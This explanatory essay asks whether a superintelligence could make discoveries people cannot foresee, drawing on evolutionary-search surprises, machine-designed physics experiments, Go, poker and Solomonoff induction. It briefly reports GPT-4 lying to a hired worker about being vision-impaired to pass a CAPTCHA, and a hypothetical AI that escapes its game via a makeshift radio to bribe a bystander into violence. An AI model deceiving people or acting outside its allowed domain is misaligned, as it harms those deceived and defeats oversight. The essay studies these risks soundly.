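# Can a greater intelligence make discoveries humans cannot foresee, with or without testing?

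## What it means to be unable to foresee a discovery

Superintelligence usually means a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system would still have to obey physical law, but it might find concepts, designs or abilities that people had not predicted and could not easily understand. People who study AI risk disagree about how likely this is, and about how much laboratory work, computing and trial and error it would take. They disagree partly because "unforeseeable" can mean several different things.

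### The air conditioner

A standard example is a person from the 10th century who is asked how to cool a house in summer. They might sensibly suggest building somewhere cooler or running river water through the rooms. If they were then given the complete blueprint of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a demonstration, they would see a closed loop of pipe with a fluid inside, partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a pump at one point and a narrow opening at another. Because nothing cold is put into the machine, a bright person of the time would have good reason to say that it won't cool the house.

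Penn State's *How Air Conditioners Work* explains that the machine works because pressure, boiling and heat are connected. A liquid takes up heat as it evaporates, which is why wet skin feels cool. The refrigerant, the fluid in the pipe, boils at such a low temperature that the air of a warm room can boil it, and this removes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the gas, which raises its pressure and temperature. At high pressure the refrigerant turns back into a liquid and releases its heat outdoors, even though the air there is warmer than the air in the room. The liquid then passes through the narrow opening, its pressure drops, it turns cold, and the cycle starts again.

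The 10th-century observer doesn't know that a fluid's boiling point changes with its pressure, that a gas heats up when compressed, or that electricity can drive a pump. Air conditioning, which relies on these facts, is now common (88% of American homes have it, according to the US Department of Energy). Without those facts, the observer could see the pipes in the blueprint but couldn't tell that the device would cool air.

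### Three ways to fail

The observer does not think of the air conditioner, does not recognise it as a solution when shown the drawing, and would not understand it even in a room it had cooled. These are separate failures because each has a different remedy.

When people fail to foresee a discovery only because they didn't think of it, they can understand it once they see it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of this from researchers who use evolutionary search, in which a program copies candidate designs, varies them at random and keeps those that score best. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They used a search to find the fastest simulated gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot could not walk without its feet ever touching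 the ground, but the search found a way. The video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows.

Anybody who hears about the elbows gets it at once, and may even feel that the team should have thought of it. Lehman and colleagues warn against that feeling, which psychologists call hindsight bias: people overestimate how predictable a thing was once they know it. (They also picked their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a kind of greatest hits, so the collection is good evidence that such surprises happen and poor evidence of how often.)

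Failing to recognise a solution is worse, because the person has already been given the answer. Clarke (1962), *Hazards of Prophecy*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on why forecasts fail, gives a clear example. Suppose a physicist in 1890 were told that two pieces of a metal, uranium 235, do nothing while apart but release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal when suddenly brought together. The physicist could have explained why this was impossible. The energy would have to come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring, compressed gas or a spinning flywheel. The description rules all of these out, and the amount is more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could give. The argument is good, but it fails because the list of energy sources omits nuclear fission. The design is very simple, so its complexity isn't what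 stops the physicist from believing the claim, and a demonstration would change the physicist's mind.

Clarke overstates the case when he adds that no scientist could ever have predicted such a device. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. Foresight comes in degrees, and a person can have the outline of a discovery without knowing the fact that makes it work.

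Seeing a machine work does not necessarily explain why it works. Once the air conditioner is switched on, the 10th-century observer stops doubting that it cools the room but still has no idea why. According to Clarke, Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would all have worked out a diesel engine or a helicopter by looking at it, once they had got over their surprise at the workmanship. But none of them would have understood a television set or a nuclear reactor, because they had no concept of an electron beam or of fission.

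Something similar can happen to a modern engineer. Adrian Thompson used evolutionary search to wire up a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Thompson then switched off the parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, reasonably assuming they did nothing, and the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling, which identifies the kind of cause but leaves most of the effect unexplained.

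Lessons would clear up the 10th-century observer's confusion, and more measurement would presumably clear up Thompson's. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for the inability to grasp a concept despite any amount of teaching. Whether humans have this limit is a separate and more speculative question.

### Cognitive uncontainability

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have names for the first two of these situations. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the alignment reference website Arbital, defines both. Cognitive uncontainability means that an agent (anything that picks actions to reach a goal) has options that people did not think of and cannot list in advance, as with walking on elbows. Strong cognitive uncontainability means that the agent's best option relies on facts that people lack, so they would not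 expect it to work even if somebody showed it to them, as with the air conditioner.

The classic reason people can't list an agent's options is that the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People can still predict the result. An amateur playing Deep Blue can be quite sure of losing, even though they can't guess its next move.

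But an agent does not have to be smarter than people to be uncontainable. As Arbital points out, an AI can be less competent than a person overall and still do unpredictable things, because it searches a part of the possibilities that people handle badly. Evolutionary search has no understanding, yet it produced the elbow walk and Thompson's circuit. Surprising its makers therefore does not show that an AI system is more intelligent than they are.

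Both conditions also depend on the domain, meaning the range of situations and actions in play. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, which can be filled in at most 362,880 orders. A computer can check every one, and a child can learn a strategy that never loses. People can therefore contain any agent in this domain, since even the most intelligent player conceivable can do no better than draw against someone who knows that strategy.

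The exception is an agent that can act outside the game. Arbital gives the example of an AI that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. Something a little like this happened in 1997, when a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry, a neural network produced by evolutionary search, won many of its matches by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and so forfeited. The domain therefore included the other students' code and the memory of the machines that ran it, as well as the board game.

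Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain "rich" if more thinking keeps producing better results. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because the improvements run out almost immediately. A domain can also be poor because it has one excellent answer among a vast number of equally bad ones. Guessing a long random password is like that because a near miss gives no hint, so a superintelligence that can only guess has little advantage over a much less intelligent guesser with the same number of tries. Stealing the password, or persuading its owner to reveal it, belongs to a much richer domain. Arbital gives human psychology as an example of a rich domain, and richer domains are more likely to contain rules that nobody has discovered yet.

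When people don't know all the rules, they also can't set a low limit on what an agent could achieve. Arbital's example is how well people in the 10th century would have done at setting an upper bound on 20th-century technology. People disagree about how far this comparison applies today, when physics and chemistry are much better understood.

### Who has to do the testing

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate two questions about testing. One is whether the AI can know that something works without trying it. The other is whether people can know what the AI will find, or whether its design works, without running it.

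Before anyone builds an air conditioner, a competent engineer today can tell from the blueprint that it will cool the house, but a 10th-century observer could not. So the party that designed a machine may have good reason to expect it to work, while the design looks like nonsense to the party that has to decide whether to switch it on.

Thompson's chip shows the reverse combination. The search used no knowledge of electronics and found what worked by trying generation after generation of circuits on the chip, yet the result surprised the person who set it up. In a third combination, an AI arrives at a mathematical theorem by thought alone, and people can check the argument line by line without running anything.

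A good argument on one question may therefore not help answer the other. Showing that an AI would come up with things nobody expected does not show that it could skip the laboratory. Even if an AI did need a laboratory, people might not see the result coming, or understand it when it arrived.

The engineer can trust the blueprint "without trying it" because earlier scientists did the experiments on gases and heat. Nobody sensible thinks a superintelligence could make discoveries with no experimental results to start from. The dispute is over how many new experiments it would need beyond those already on record.

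### Simulation, experiment and proof

There is more than one way to find out whether something works, and the differences matter. Simulation means computing how a system will behave from a model of its rules and its starting state. A weather forecast is the everyday example: the rules are the physics of air and water, the starting state is this morning's measurements, and a computer works out tomorrow. An experiment means acting on the real system and observing what happens, like turning a key in a lock to see whether the door opens. ("Testing" has the same sense here.)

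In a formal proof, every step is explicit enough for a computer program, such as Lean, to check. The fact being proved can be simple, such as that two odd numbers add up to an even number. If two piles each hold an odd number of socks, pairing them off within each pile leaves one sock over in each. Those two make a pair, so the total is even. This argument works for piles of any size, without counting the socks. A formal version would define "odd" and spell out each step of the algebra, and the program would accept or reject the whole proof.

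Verification means establishing, by any method, that a proposed answer or design is right. Simulation, proof and experiment can all do this, but each has limits. A simulation is only as accurate as its model. When William Punch and some physicists ran an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, scoring the results with the physicists' own model of the forces, the search put all the atoms at the same point in space because the model didn't rule that out. A proof has the same weakness. It can establish that a machine obeying certain equations will cool a room, but not that the refrigerant in the pipe obeys them. An experiment tests the real refrigerant, but only under the conditions in which it is run. Thompson's circuit passed every test in the laboratory, but according to Lehman and colleagues it worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

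Running a program is hard to classify among these. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This means no general shortcut exists, though people can still prove useful things about particular programs. The same limit applies to an AI. But a superintelligence that has to run a program to learn what it does can do so privately on a computer, and outside observers might see no experiment.

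### Why this bears on catastrophic risk

Estimates of what a dangerous AI could do usually start from a list of routes people have already thought of. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main danger thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. Google then tests models against specific scenarios and deems the risk from a model acceptable if it reaches none of the thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track a capability most closely only if they can measure it and identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm. Both companies leave some room for surprise. Google keeps looking for further areas of risk, and OpenAI's highest thresholds cover new kinds of threat with no ready precedent, though only within biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An earlier beta version of the *Preparedness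 Framework* listed "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of five key elements, but it is not among the four headings of the 2025 version. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), staff treat a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a sensible precaution against underrating an ability already on the list, but it offers little protection against an ability nobody thought to include.

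## Arguments for expecting discoveries nobody foresees

A list of foreseeable dangers is adequate if it leaves out nothing important. Some people expect such a list to miss something important once AI systems are much smarter than their makers, and they rely mostly on four arguments. Their critics reply that the laws of nature are now well known and already rule out a great deal.

### Past surprises

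One argument concerns complicated, partly understood domains. The usual example is human psychology. Nobody fully understands what can change a person's mind, and the methods people have found so far were often surprising. So there are probably more methods to find, and some of them would look useless to us even if somebody described them in full. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes this as one of two common arguments for strong cognitive uncontainability.

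The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't show how powerful the remaining surprises are. People have always tried to persuade, cheat and seduce one another, so the most effective tricks may already be common knowledge.

Competitive games give some reason to doubt that. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised experts. It is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and both are curated sets. One story is about Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em in 2017. With $100 in the pot, a human would normally bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 at the boldest. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals with the second-best possible hand spent five minutes wondering whether it was a bluff.

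Noam Brown, who led the Libratus team, says that good players had long ignored such huge bets because bad players make them. They knew about the option but didn't recognise how good it was. Huge bets are now much more popular in high-stakes poker. The discovery is only partly about psychology, because a well-balanced mix of bluffs and strong hands is hard to answer even for a player who feels no pressure.

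Psychology played a larger part in the success of Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. When playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets early and left the border with France weak. Most opponents playing France didn't attack, because they didn't see a Germany with so many fleets as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that copying the opening would improve a strong player's average results, but won't play it in full because it feels too risky.

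The best-known story of an AI system deceiving a person is much less surprising, because any con artist could have thought of the lie. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and it told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues explain that a researcher had suggested hiring somebody and passed the messages along, but the lie came from the model.

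The other argument from history is that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the technology of the 20th, although their brains were the same as ours. If less knowledge can keep equally intelligent people from foreseeing discoveries, less intelligence should be able to do so too. It would also be odd if ours were the first generation to have all the true laws of nature.

But the two centuries differed mostly in knowledge, much of it from experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a greater intelligence could get the same facts by thinking alone.

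A law can also be reliable without being the final truth. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's more than a century ago, but engineers still use Newton's to build bridges. Where people have tested a law very precisely, a surprise has to come from untested conditions or from combinations nobody has worked out. That leaves plenty of room for surprises, but much less than there was in the 10th century.

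### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The third argument starts from chess and doesn't depend on history. An amateur playing Deep Blue is sure of losing but can't guess its next move. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, describes how people become surer of the outcome and less sure of the moves as they come to think a program is more intelligent. By analogy, people should expect a superintelligence to reach its goals by means they did not foresee.

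Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Similarly, it argues, an agent that builds a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

The argument is sound for chess, but predicting the outcome without predicting the moves requires a known goal and a winnable position, both of which chess provides. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, and the rules defined winning. If people don't know a superintelligence's goal, they can't predict the outcome either. Even with a known goal, Deep Blue would probably lose to a competent amateur if it had to start without its queen and both rooks.

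Chess also shows only the milder kind of surprise. An amateur can list all the legal moves in a position, usually a few dozen, without knowing which is best. If the amateur watches the winning line played out to checkmate, no hidden fact makes the result mysterious. An argument from chess to strong cognitive uncontainability needs the further premise that the smarter agent knows relevant facts that people don't, and chess gives no evidence for that.

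### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, turns the same idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

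Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict an intelligent system's specific actions, even when its goals are known. At best, the proof rules out a person who could do this every time without help. Predicting some of the actions is much easier. For example, a child can predict that a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe will block an opponent who threatens to complete a row.

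People can also predict a decision without being able to think of it themselves. If the program doesn't use random numbers, somebody with a second copy could run it first on the same inputs and read off the answer. Arbital's version excludes this case with the words "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's has no such condition. One could reply that a person with a copy of a superintelligence is in effect as smart as one, but then the proof is only about people working alone.

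Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random predictions remain possible, and much of the paper covers what other people think is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thinks anyone who knew its values could predict roughly what it would make from the matter there. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, nobody can work out the fine detail without running every step, but they can use a shortcut to predict the large-scale pattern.

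So the proof leaves room for predicting outcomes and for ruling out whole classes of action. It doesn't by itself establish Yampolskiy's broader conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. Nobody can predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can be certain that a bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one. Safety needs guarantees like that. They are hard to get in the real world because nobody has the complete rules, which is the same problem as in the argument about partly known domains.

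### What known laws rule out

In some domains people do know the rules very well. A standard example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, and lead has 82 while gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, and their energies are far too small to remove protons from the nucleus.

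This may sound like Clarke's physicist of 1890, whose argument failed because it needed a complete list of energy sources. But the claim about lead covers only chemical reagents, whose behaviour people have measured very precisely and can explain from the underlying physics. It's a safer claim because it is narrower. (A particle accelerator can knock protons out of a lead nucleus, so there are other ways to get the gold.)

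Another argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy is old and has billions of stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. If faster-than-light travel were possible, older civilisations would probably have discovered it and could have reached us from much further away, which would make their absence even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence against faster-than-light travel, whatever surprises remain in physics.

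An empty sky is only weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody else is out there. If somebody is, suppose the chance of our seeing nothing is 60% if faster-than-light travel is impossible and 10% if it is possible. The overall chance of an empty sky is then 80% if it is impossible and 55% if it is possible. Somebody who gave faster-than-light travel a 1% chance before considering the sky should lower this to about 0.7%. The argument also works only for abilities that would be visible from very far away, which a new poison or a better way of persuading people would not be.

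### What known laws leave open

The usual reply to the argument from known laws is that people can know the laws without knowing what can be built under them. Go is the clearest example, because people invented its rules and can learn them in a few minutes. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and on move 37 of the second game it played a type of move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, and David Silver of DeepMind said AlphaGo's move broke a convention they learn as children.

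Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match briefly stopped talking, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. Experts had not thought of the move, and many did not recognise it as a good one even after it was played.

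They soon understood the move. Silver says it is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by playing against itself for 40 days, first rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences.

Go shows how much can stay undiscovered even when everyone knows all the rules. It also suggests a limit to this kind of surprise. When people know the rules, a long enough calculation could in principle show them whether a proposed design would work, even if they could never have thought of it, because the facts they lack follow from what they already know.

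### Machine-designed physics experiments

Physicists can test this with real equipment. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) write in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that people find quantum experiments hard to design because quantum effects are unintuitive and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly.

Mario Krenn began working on the problem in 2014 with a program that combined virtual lasers, crystals and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors) at random. The program calculated what each arrangement would do to light and kept the useful ones as new building blocks. Krenn wanted to produce complicated forms of entanglement, a quantum link that makes measurements on separate particles match. He explains this complexity with colours. If two photons can both be red or both be green, the link has two dimensions, and adding blue makes three. Krenn gave the program two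 crystals that could each produce a three-dimensional pair, and assumed that together they could yield at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

A week later the program had found a way to get ten. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Krenn first thought the program had a bug. Krenn and his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, discussed it for several days before they found the explanation. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second one did, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open at once, which supplied the extra dimension.

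Krenn was shown a working design and thought it was impossible, because he lacked a fact. This is strong cognitive uncontainability on a small scale, produced by a program with no general intelligence. But the missing fact had already been published. Leonard Mandel's group had used the same trick in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, although nobody had connected it with complex entanglement. A physicist who knew Mandel's work well might have recognised the design at once, so whether a discovery is strongly uncontainable depends on what the person looking at it knows.

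The find also led to a connection between quantum experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. When Krenn's group counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a known sequence from graph theory. Physicists can now answer some questions about quantum experiments by translating them into graph theory.

Something similar happened with entanglement swapping, a way of linking two photons that have never met. Zeilinger's group had proposed the standard design in 1993. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt used newer software to look for the best design, the result looked nothing like the standard one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes Krenn as "convinced that it must be wrong". The new design was simpler and used ideas from a neighbouring field. A mathematical analysis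 showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked. Krenn had failed to recognise a good design, but a calculation corrected him before anyone built it, as one would expect when the laws are known.

The largest search was for better gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO, the American observatory, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and looks for changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate that a laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, even before choosing how reflective each part should be. That is too many to check one at a time, so they simulated a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters, in which making a mirror fully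 transparent is the same as removing it. Up to 463 adjustable numbers could then describe a huge variety of detectors, and a program could improve a design by changing the numbers a little at a time.

The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. The comparison was fair because the team first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. The best designs were about two to five times as sensitive as the tuned version. The designs improved in sudden jumps, each time the program found a new strategy.

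Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the 2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were incomprehensible. Even after the team cleaned them up, he would have called one ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The physicists needed months to understand what an extra three-kilometre ring was doing. It probably relied on a theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had published decades earlier and nobody had tried. This case shows all three failures, though the physicists eventually overcame the last one. Adhikari thinks that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if its designers had known the trick.

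But these detectors exist only in simulation, and a design can also look strange because the simulation is wrong. When Krenn and colleagues checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program found useless designs that were excellent at exactly those frequencies. Some of the simplified designs also had far too much noise from heat, so the team had to optimise them again.

More recent systems do more of the design work. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) describes a language model from Arlt's group that generates blueprints for families of quantum experiments, some of which produce previously unknown states.

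### Surprises that come from knowing less

Several of the best examples of surprising discoveries don't fit Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to wire up a circuit that would produce a steady signal, and deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs for its timing. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal wasn't steady. The search had made a radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Its signal had looked steady enough to score well because each test lasted only two thousandths of a second.

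Arbital's imaginary AI that turns its transistors into a radio therefore has a real counterpart, produced by a process with no knowledge of radios. The researchers hadn't thought of this option, but they understood it once they had traced the signal.

A neural network surprised its makers in a similar way after they trained it to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The network kept the plasma stable with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, says the reactor's physicists were amazed that this worked at all. They then asked the team never to do it again, because it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The network used those coils because it had no information about the strain, which was the reason human engineers avoided them. The physicists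 had not recognised that the method would work, but they were right that it was a bad idea.

### Where options are cheap to try

Nearly all these finds came from systems that could easily try a great many options. A program can play millions of games of Go or poker against itself, or change a simulated detector without building anything. Bird and Layzell's circuits were real hardware, but a computer could rewire them by flipping switches. Krenn and colleagues expect searches like theirs to succeed wherever a problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. Mathematics is similar because a computer can check a formal proof. AI systems have now solved some important open problems in mathematics by themselves.

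When each trial needs a laboratory, people have usually done more of the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the example of GNoME and MatterGen, two AI systems that proposed very large numbers of new crystals. The systems estimated which crystals would be stable, but people had to make them. People also designed the machine-learning search that found halicin, a possible new antibiotic, and checked the results. Robots can run some of the trials. One mobile robot did 688 experiments in eight days and improved a light-driven catalyst sixfold.

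So far, robot laboratories have mostly searched among options that people had laid out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses Adam, a robot that chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes. Adam could decide which strain to grow and under what conditions, but people had fixed the kinds of action and measurement in advance. Adam could not have made a discovery that needed a new kind of instrument.

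## How much can be inferred from data already in hand

An AI without a laboratory would still have everything that people have measured and written down. Nobody has drawn every conclusion that these records allow. Krenn's program, for example, found a new use for a technique that other physicists had published about twenty years earlier. A superintelligence could presumably learn a lot from existing records alone, but people disagree about how much. The boldest claim is that it could think of Einstein's theory of gravity after watching an apple fall for a fraction of a second.

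### Measuring evidence in bits

The claim relies on measuring evidence in bits. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. If the evidence would be twice as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false, the odds on the hypothesis double, and the evidence is worth one bit. Evidence that would be eight times as likely is worth three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

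Suppose a detective knows that one of the million people in a city wrote an anonymous letter. A clue that fits the writer and half of everybody else cuts the list of suspects in half. Ten clues like that leave about a thousand names and 20 leave about one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So 20 bits of evidence can single out one hypothesis in a million. (Strictly speaking, they bring it to about even odds against all the others put together. Another ten bits would make it about a thousand to one.)

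Twenty bits is tiny by computing standards. An uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel picture from a basic webcam, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains more than 7 million bits. But a bit of data can provide less than a bit of evidence. The detective learns nothing from a second copy of the letter, or from a clue that would be equally likely whoever wrote the letter.

### Solomonoff induction

Unlike the detective, who starts with a list of suspects, somebody looking for a law of nature needs priors even for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. Solomonoff induction, proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, provides them by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program that is *n* bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. New data rule out every program whose output doesn't match them. The remaining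 programs predict what comes next, and the shorter ones count for more.

For example, suppose the data are a thousand digits that go 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A program that keeps repeating "01" might take 50 bits. A program that stores and prints all the digits would take at least 1,000. Both match the data perfectly, but the short one has at least 2⁹⁵⁰ times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing.

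It follows that picking out a law takes roughly as many bits of evidence as there are in the shortest program that expresses it. Some people think the known laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). If so, one webcam picture has about 900 times as many bits as needed, provided those bits help to pick out the laws.

No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. People use it as an upper limit on what anyone could infer, and even a superintelligence would fall short of it by some unknown amount.

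### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, uses this limit in *That Alien Message*, a story on the website Read the Sequences. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth, carrying one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. People work out that the bits form a kind of picture, then spend ten years trying to guess the physics of the place it shows, until a second picture arrives.

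Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the available data efficiently. In his view, a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that showed a bent blade of grass.

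Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. He thinks people wrongly assume this limit is close to what a clever human could learn.

But the people in the story need more data too. After the first picture they have two leading theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture rule out one of them. The third picture forces a major change to the other. Much later, they get onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers, and learn from experiments the aliens have already done.

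### What three frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its middle move further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. A typical webcam takes 30 frames per second, so by then an apple that started from rest would have fallen about two centimetres.

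After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because each mostly repeats the last. By the 20th frame, the superintelligence would be nearly sure that the apple falls with constant acceleration, and the 21st would add almost nothing. A better camera doesn't necessarily help either. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly more informative than a Game Boy camera if the lens cap is on.

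A more serious difficulty is that many laws fit the same frames. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, but the ground might also push or pull on everything with a constant force. The apple could have some invisible property like electric charge. Or the camera could be on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires an object somewhere out of shot with about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in the picture, and titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would count against that. (This seems a bit harsh. Somebody who had thought of attraction between masses might well think of planets, and nothing about a webcam suggests that the world ends at the edge of the frame.)

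Two apples make things worse. By Newton's law, the force between two masses is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, this gives

*F* = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the gravitational force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple moves ½*at*², or about 1.3 nanometres, towards the other. (The acceleration in titotal's post is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If one pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, each apple moves about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

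The webcam shows two objects falling side by side without moving toward each other. To anybody who doesn't know about the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help, because two apples close together also change the flow of air around them, which could pull them together slightly. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 18th century, but he had to build an apparatus with a ball of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that discovering a law requires observations that isolate one variable, and that such observations rarely happen by accident.

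The exact form of Newton's law also can't be inferred from the frames. They don't even show that gravity depends on distance, because it gets stronger by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. The inverse square is a natural guess in three dimensions for someone who already knows that gravity weakens with distance, since anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out in proportion to the surface area of a sphere.

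### Whether general relativity is simple

Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple near the ground differ by roughly one part in a billion. No webcam could detect this, so the three frames provide essentially no evidence for choosing between the two theories. Whichever theory was more probable before the first frame is still more probable after the third, so the dispute is about priors.

titotal thinks there is no reason to consider general relativity when simpler theories explain everything in the picture. Defenders reply that this confuses a theory that is short to state with one that is quick to calculate. Solving Einstein's equations on a computer is very hard, but Solomonoff's priors depend only on length, and the central equation of general relativity fits on one line. Most of the work is in defining the symbols. People tend to forget that Newton's theory also needs definitions,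 because flat space feels too obvious to need describing. A mind that had studied every kind of geometry might find curved space about as simple.

General relativity looks simple to somebody who already knows what Einstein knew in 1915. By then there was strong evidence that nothing can outrun light and that moving clocks run slow, and Newton's theory doesn't fit with either. But that evidence came from experiments on light and electricity, which the three frames don't include. The colours, shadows and reflections on the apple might provide other evidence, but a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which is not enough to reconstruct a spectrum.

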